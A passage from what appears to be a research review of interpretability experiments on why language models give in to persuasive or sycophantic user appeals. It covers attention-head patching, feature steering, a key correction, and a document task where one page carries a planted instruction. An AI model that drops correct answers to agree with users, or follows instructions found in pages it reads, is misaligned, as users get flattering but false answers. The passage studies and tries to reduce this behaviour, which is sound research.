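| Plain run | Plain run | 2.4 |
| Pressured run | Pressured run | −1.2 |
| Plain run | Pressured run | 1.8 |
| Pressured run | Plain run | −1.6 |

Restoring both the attention weights and the values moves the push by 3.6, and restoring only the weights moves it by 3.0, a ratio of 0.83. Restoring only the values moves it by −0.4, because the head still attends mostly to the wrong option and now copies it more strongly. The remaining 1.0 appears only when both change together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

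The ratio also depends on the scale used. In logits, Llama's head gains 2.927 with the weights alone and 3.091 with its whole output, a ratio of 0.95. On the document task, OLMo's head did slightly better with the weights alone (21.31 points) than with its whole output (21.17), so the ratio exceeds 100% and can't be a true share. Single-head results also leave out interactions between heads. Copying the outputs of Qwen's two decision heads together raised the correct option's probability by 79.69 points, well above the sum of their separate gains.

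Sun and colleagues ran another experiment that is especially useful for the dispute about sycophancy. They rewrote the appeals to avoid naming the promoted answer, for example by replacing "Herodotus" with "the Father of History". The appeals worked less often (on Llama, the rate of wrong answers fell from 46.65% to 33.59%), but the same heads ranked highest. This time the researchers kept the total attention on the option list at its pressured level and restored only how the head divided it among the options, so no attention moved from the appeal to the options. Llama's correct option still gained 51.16 points, compared with 55.42 when they restored the head's whole output. These gains closed 62% and 67% of the gap between the plain and pressured runs, so about a third of the appeal's effect remained even after they restored the whole output.

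### What moves the attention

The weights of a decision head change because its inputs change. Sun and colleagues looked for a simple description of the relevant input and found one number per token. If $r_q$ is the residual stream at the final token and $r_j$ the one at token $j$, the head's attention score is approximately

$$(u_q\cdot r_q)\;\times\;c\;\times\;(u_k\cdot r_j),$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions and $c$ is a constant. (This leaves out the encoding of token positions, which hardly affected which option won.) The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product was positive. The option with the largest $u_k\cdot r_j$ therefore gets the most attention. On held-out prompts for the factual questions, this approximation picked about three quarters of the three tokens to which Llama's head attended most.

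To test it, they removed this feature from all the keys and added it back at the end of one option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. Llama then selected that option 56% of the time and Qwen 90%, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options. Random directions had almost no effect.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because they fitted $u_k$ to reproduce the head's attention scores, so pushing along it should change attention almost by construction. Eight standard deviations is also a very large push. *Whose Effect Is It* (2026) shows that a problem like the one Makelov and colleagues found with patching a single direction can also affect attention. Such a patch can raise a head's attention to a token even where copying the whole activation would leave that attention unchanged.

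The argument depends on evidence that persuasive text changes this feature in an ordinary run. To test this, Sun and colleagues made versions of the appeals in which a phrase such as "a person" replaced the name of the promoted answer. They then copied the output of one attention layer at a time, at the option tokens, between the named and unnamed versions. Copying had a large effect on the answer at only a few layers, usually several layers before the decision heads. Copying the output of those layers also changed how the feature at the correct option compared with the feature at the promoted option.

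They traced part of this to eight earlier heads in each model. In Llama, copying these heads' outputs from the named version into the unnamed one closed 72% of the gap in the correct option's probability, and copying them the other way closed 46%. In Gemma, the figures were 12% and 63%.

Sun and colleagues describe these heads as reading persuasive keywords. When they read from the text of the promoted option, they gave 39.7% of their attention to the appeal, and pieces of the name received about six times as much attention as their share of the tokens would predict. But more than half of the attention inside the appeal went to other ordinary words. The selection also favoured heads that attended to the appeal, so the attention figures don't independently confirm what the heads do.

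The most convincing test traces the effect from an upstream layer through attention to the answer. When the researchers patched the upstream layer but held the decision heads' attention at its original values, the change in the answer largely disappeared, which shows that the effect needs the shift in attention. They also copied only the attention produced by the upstream patch into an untouched run. This reproduced much of the change, which shows that the shift can produce much of the effect without the patch. Together, the results show that attention here mediates an effect that starts in an earlier layer.

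### A correction to the keys

Sun and colleagues used this account to build a remedy. They left the model's weights alone and trained a small correction that reads two features of each token and adjusts the token's key, only for the decision heads and only at the final token. The results on questions held out from training were:

| | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-3 12B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
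| Factual questions: accuracy under persuasion, before | 53.7% | 67.6% | 48.8% | 52.4% |
| After | 75.1% | 79.9% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| Decisions on plain prompts preserved | 95.2% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Documents: promoted page chosen, before | 83.7% | 51.6% | 47.1% | 51.6% |
| After | 36.6% | 22.9% | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Decisions on plain prompts preserved | 75.2% | 82.4% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

On factual questions, the correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12.3 to 41.3 points and left at least 95% of the decisions made without persuasion unchanged, although the test sets were small and the confidence intervals for those shares extend down to about 88%. On a type of appeal left out of training, it raised accuracy by 8.5 to 45.2 points. It disrupted ordinary decisions much more on the document task. In OLMo, it nearly eliminated choices of the promoted page but also changed 32% of choices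 when no page contained an instruction.

The user in the factual test is always wrong, so the test can't show whether the correction also makes a model reject good appeals. It may, because the same heads also take part in justified changes of answer. Sun and colleagues tested the heads on pairs of prompts, one ambiguous and one with added context that settles the question. Copying the decision head's output from the informative prompt into the ambiguous one produced the supported answer in 44.6% of cases in Llama, 47.4% in Gemma and 40.4% in OLMo. The rates for Qwen's two heads were only 6.0% and 1.4%, partly because that model strongly preferred "cannot be determined".

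### Sycophancy cues and training stages

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that some of the same heads matter when the user gives a brief opinion, such as "I think the answer is X", instead of a long appeal. Head 24 of layer 17 was important in Llama-3.1, the successor to the version Sun and colleagues used, and head 19 of layer 18 was important in the same version of OLMo-2 that they used.

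Gupta and colleagues also transplanted attention patterns, but between two stages of a model's training instead of between a plain and a pressured prompt. They compared versions of Tulu-3 8B and OLMo-2 7B before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which had made both models somewhat easier to sway. Each version ran on the same prompt with the other's attention weights in six middle layers. If $S$ is the amount by which a cue raises the probability of the wrong option it names, the share of the difference that moved is

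$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}}.$$

The fraction was between 0.61 and 0.73, whichever version received the other's attention. In the main comparison, the final stage had raised $S$ by only about 7 percentage points in each model, and the swap explains most of that increase. The fraction doesn't cover the cue's effect before the final stage, so it doesn't mean that attention in those layers explains 61% to 73% of sycophancy.

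Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six layers must move more than twice as much as any control set. Tulu failed this test because random sets that happened to include layer 17 moved 0.63 to 0.74. Layer 17 contains the important head, which would explain the failure, but they noticed this only afterwards. For each model, they then drew 20 new random sets that avoided the relevant layers, and none moved as much as 0.3. Copying only the value vectors in the six layers moved 0.33 to 0.38 in Tulu. Added to the 0.72 and 0.73 from the attention weights, the total exceeds 1, which is another sign that such shares overlap.

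The researchers also tested heads they had labelled "readers" because these attended most to the letter of the option named in the cue. In Tulu, they scaled the readers' attention to the cue to match the other version's, but the answers moved no closer to that version's. In OLMo, the same procedure moved the answers a little over a third of the way. Part of the problem is that a reader's attention also reflects the answer the model is about to give. Even without a cue, the readers attended most to a given wrong letter on 22% to 47% of the questions the model answered with that letter, but on only 4% of those it answered correctly.

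*Gotta Catch them all* reports that the attention of head 12 in layer 26 shifted more than any other head's when a model played sycophantic characters, but that removing this head barely changed the output.

### What this does for the disputed claim

The transplants show that attention weights can be more than a by-product of a reversal, because restoring them in a single head can restore much of the support for the right answer. This is evidence against dismissing all explanations based on attention.

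Transplanting attention patterns changes which of the four options the decision heads select. Most of the benefit remains when the total attention on those options stays fixed, and on the factual questions, the prompt contains no evidence for the correct answer apart from the option itself. The transplants therefore don't show that a model gives in because it attends less to the evidence. Saying that a head selects a different option is close to saying that the model has changed its choice. To explain why it did so, we have to examine the feature on the option tokens and the earlier heads that alter it.

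The researchers found these heads by patching every head, and looked at attention only afterwards. If they had searched for the largest shift in attention instead, they could easily have picked a head that does nothing.

The results may not extend far beyond the setting of these experiments. Sun and colleagues' models never gave an answer before the appeal, so they had nothing to retract. Gupta and colleagues tested retractions after a challenge, and copying the outputs of their main heads from the first turn reversed 75% of them in Gemma-2 2B and 44% in Llama-3.1 8B. But they copied whole outputs rather than attention patterns alone, so the role of attention is unclear. Chen and colleagues also found that models rely on largely different heads when a user asks "Are you sure?" than when a user states an opinion. The heads mattered much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions,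 the same kind of patch reversed 15.6% of sycophantic answers in Gemma-2 2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1 8B, and patching random heads in Llama reversed almost as many. All of these are open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

Reducing attention to the user also makes correct cues less helpful, the same drawback as boosting attention to an image. When Gupta and colleagues cut the attention weight on the cue to a tenth throughout Gemma-2 2B, they removed 75% of the wrong answers the cue had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue had added.

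### Images and documents

The closest experiment with images comes from Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They then separately copied queries, keys and values from a run with a different image and request.

When Gandikota and colleagues copied the queries of eight heads from another run, the model looked for that run's shape in its own image and gave that shape's letter 81.0% of the time. Copying the keys of image tokens made it look for its own shape in the other image's layout (83.1%). Copying both changed where the model read from in 95.0% of cases. Copying the values at this stage left the answer unchanged 95.4% of the time, but mainly because later heads read the letter. The researchers also found that heads chosen by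 causal effect were better at reading the location than heads chosen by where they attend.

This shows that a transplant can redirect what an image model reads, but nobody in the experiment disagrees with the model. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies a conflict between an image of a blue banana and the expectation that bananas are yellow. It patches vectors in nine models. Patching those at the image tokens had most of the effect, while patching those at the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers. This method tests what the image tokens contain rather than how much attention they get.

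*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes work on text by Ortu and colleagues, who edited attention patterns in two models when the prompt contradicted stored knowledge. The right choice of heads may depend on the details of the conflict, because *Memory vs. Context* (2026) cites evidence that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring stored knowledge can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly. Sun and colleagues' document task is closer to the case in dispute, because the model can read the pages as evidence and the transplant covered both the pages and the options. But the pressure in that task comes from one of the pages, not from a user.

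A video version would need two transplants. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the glass table and 10% to the rest of the video when the user's message is neutral. When the user claims that the table is wooden, these weights change to 5% and 15%. One transplant restores both original weights, which takes 20 points of attention from other tokens. The other keeps the video's total at 20% but restores the original proportions, so the table gets 15% and the rest of the video gets 5%. If the second transplant is enough to make the model answer "glass" again, the claim had mainly shifted the head's attention within the video. If only the first works, the total amount of attention to the video may have mattered, provided that the extra 20 points came from neutral text and not from the user's claim.
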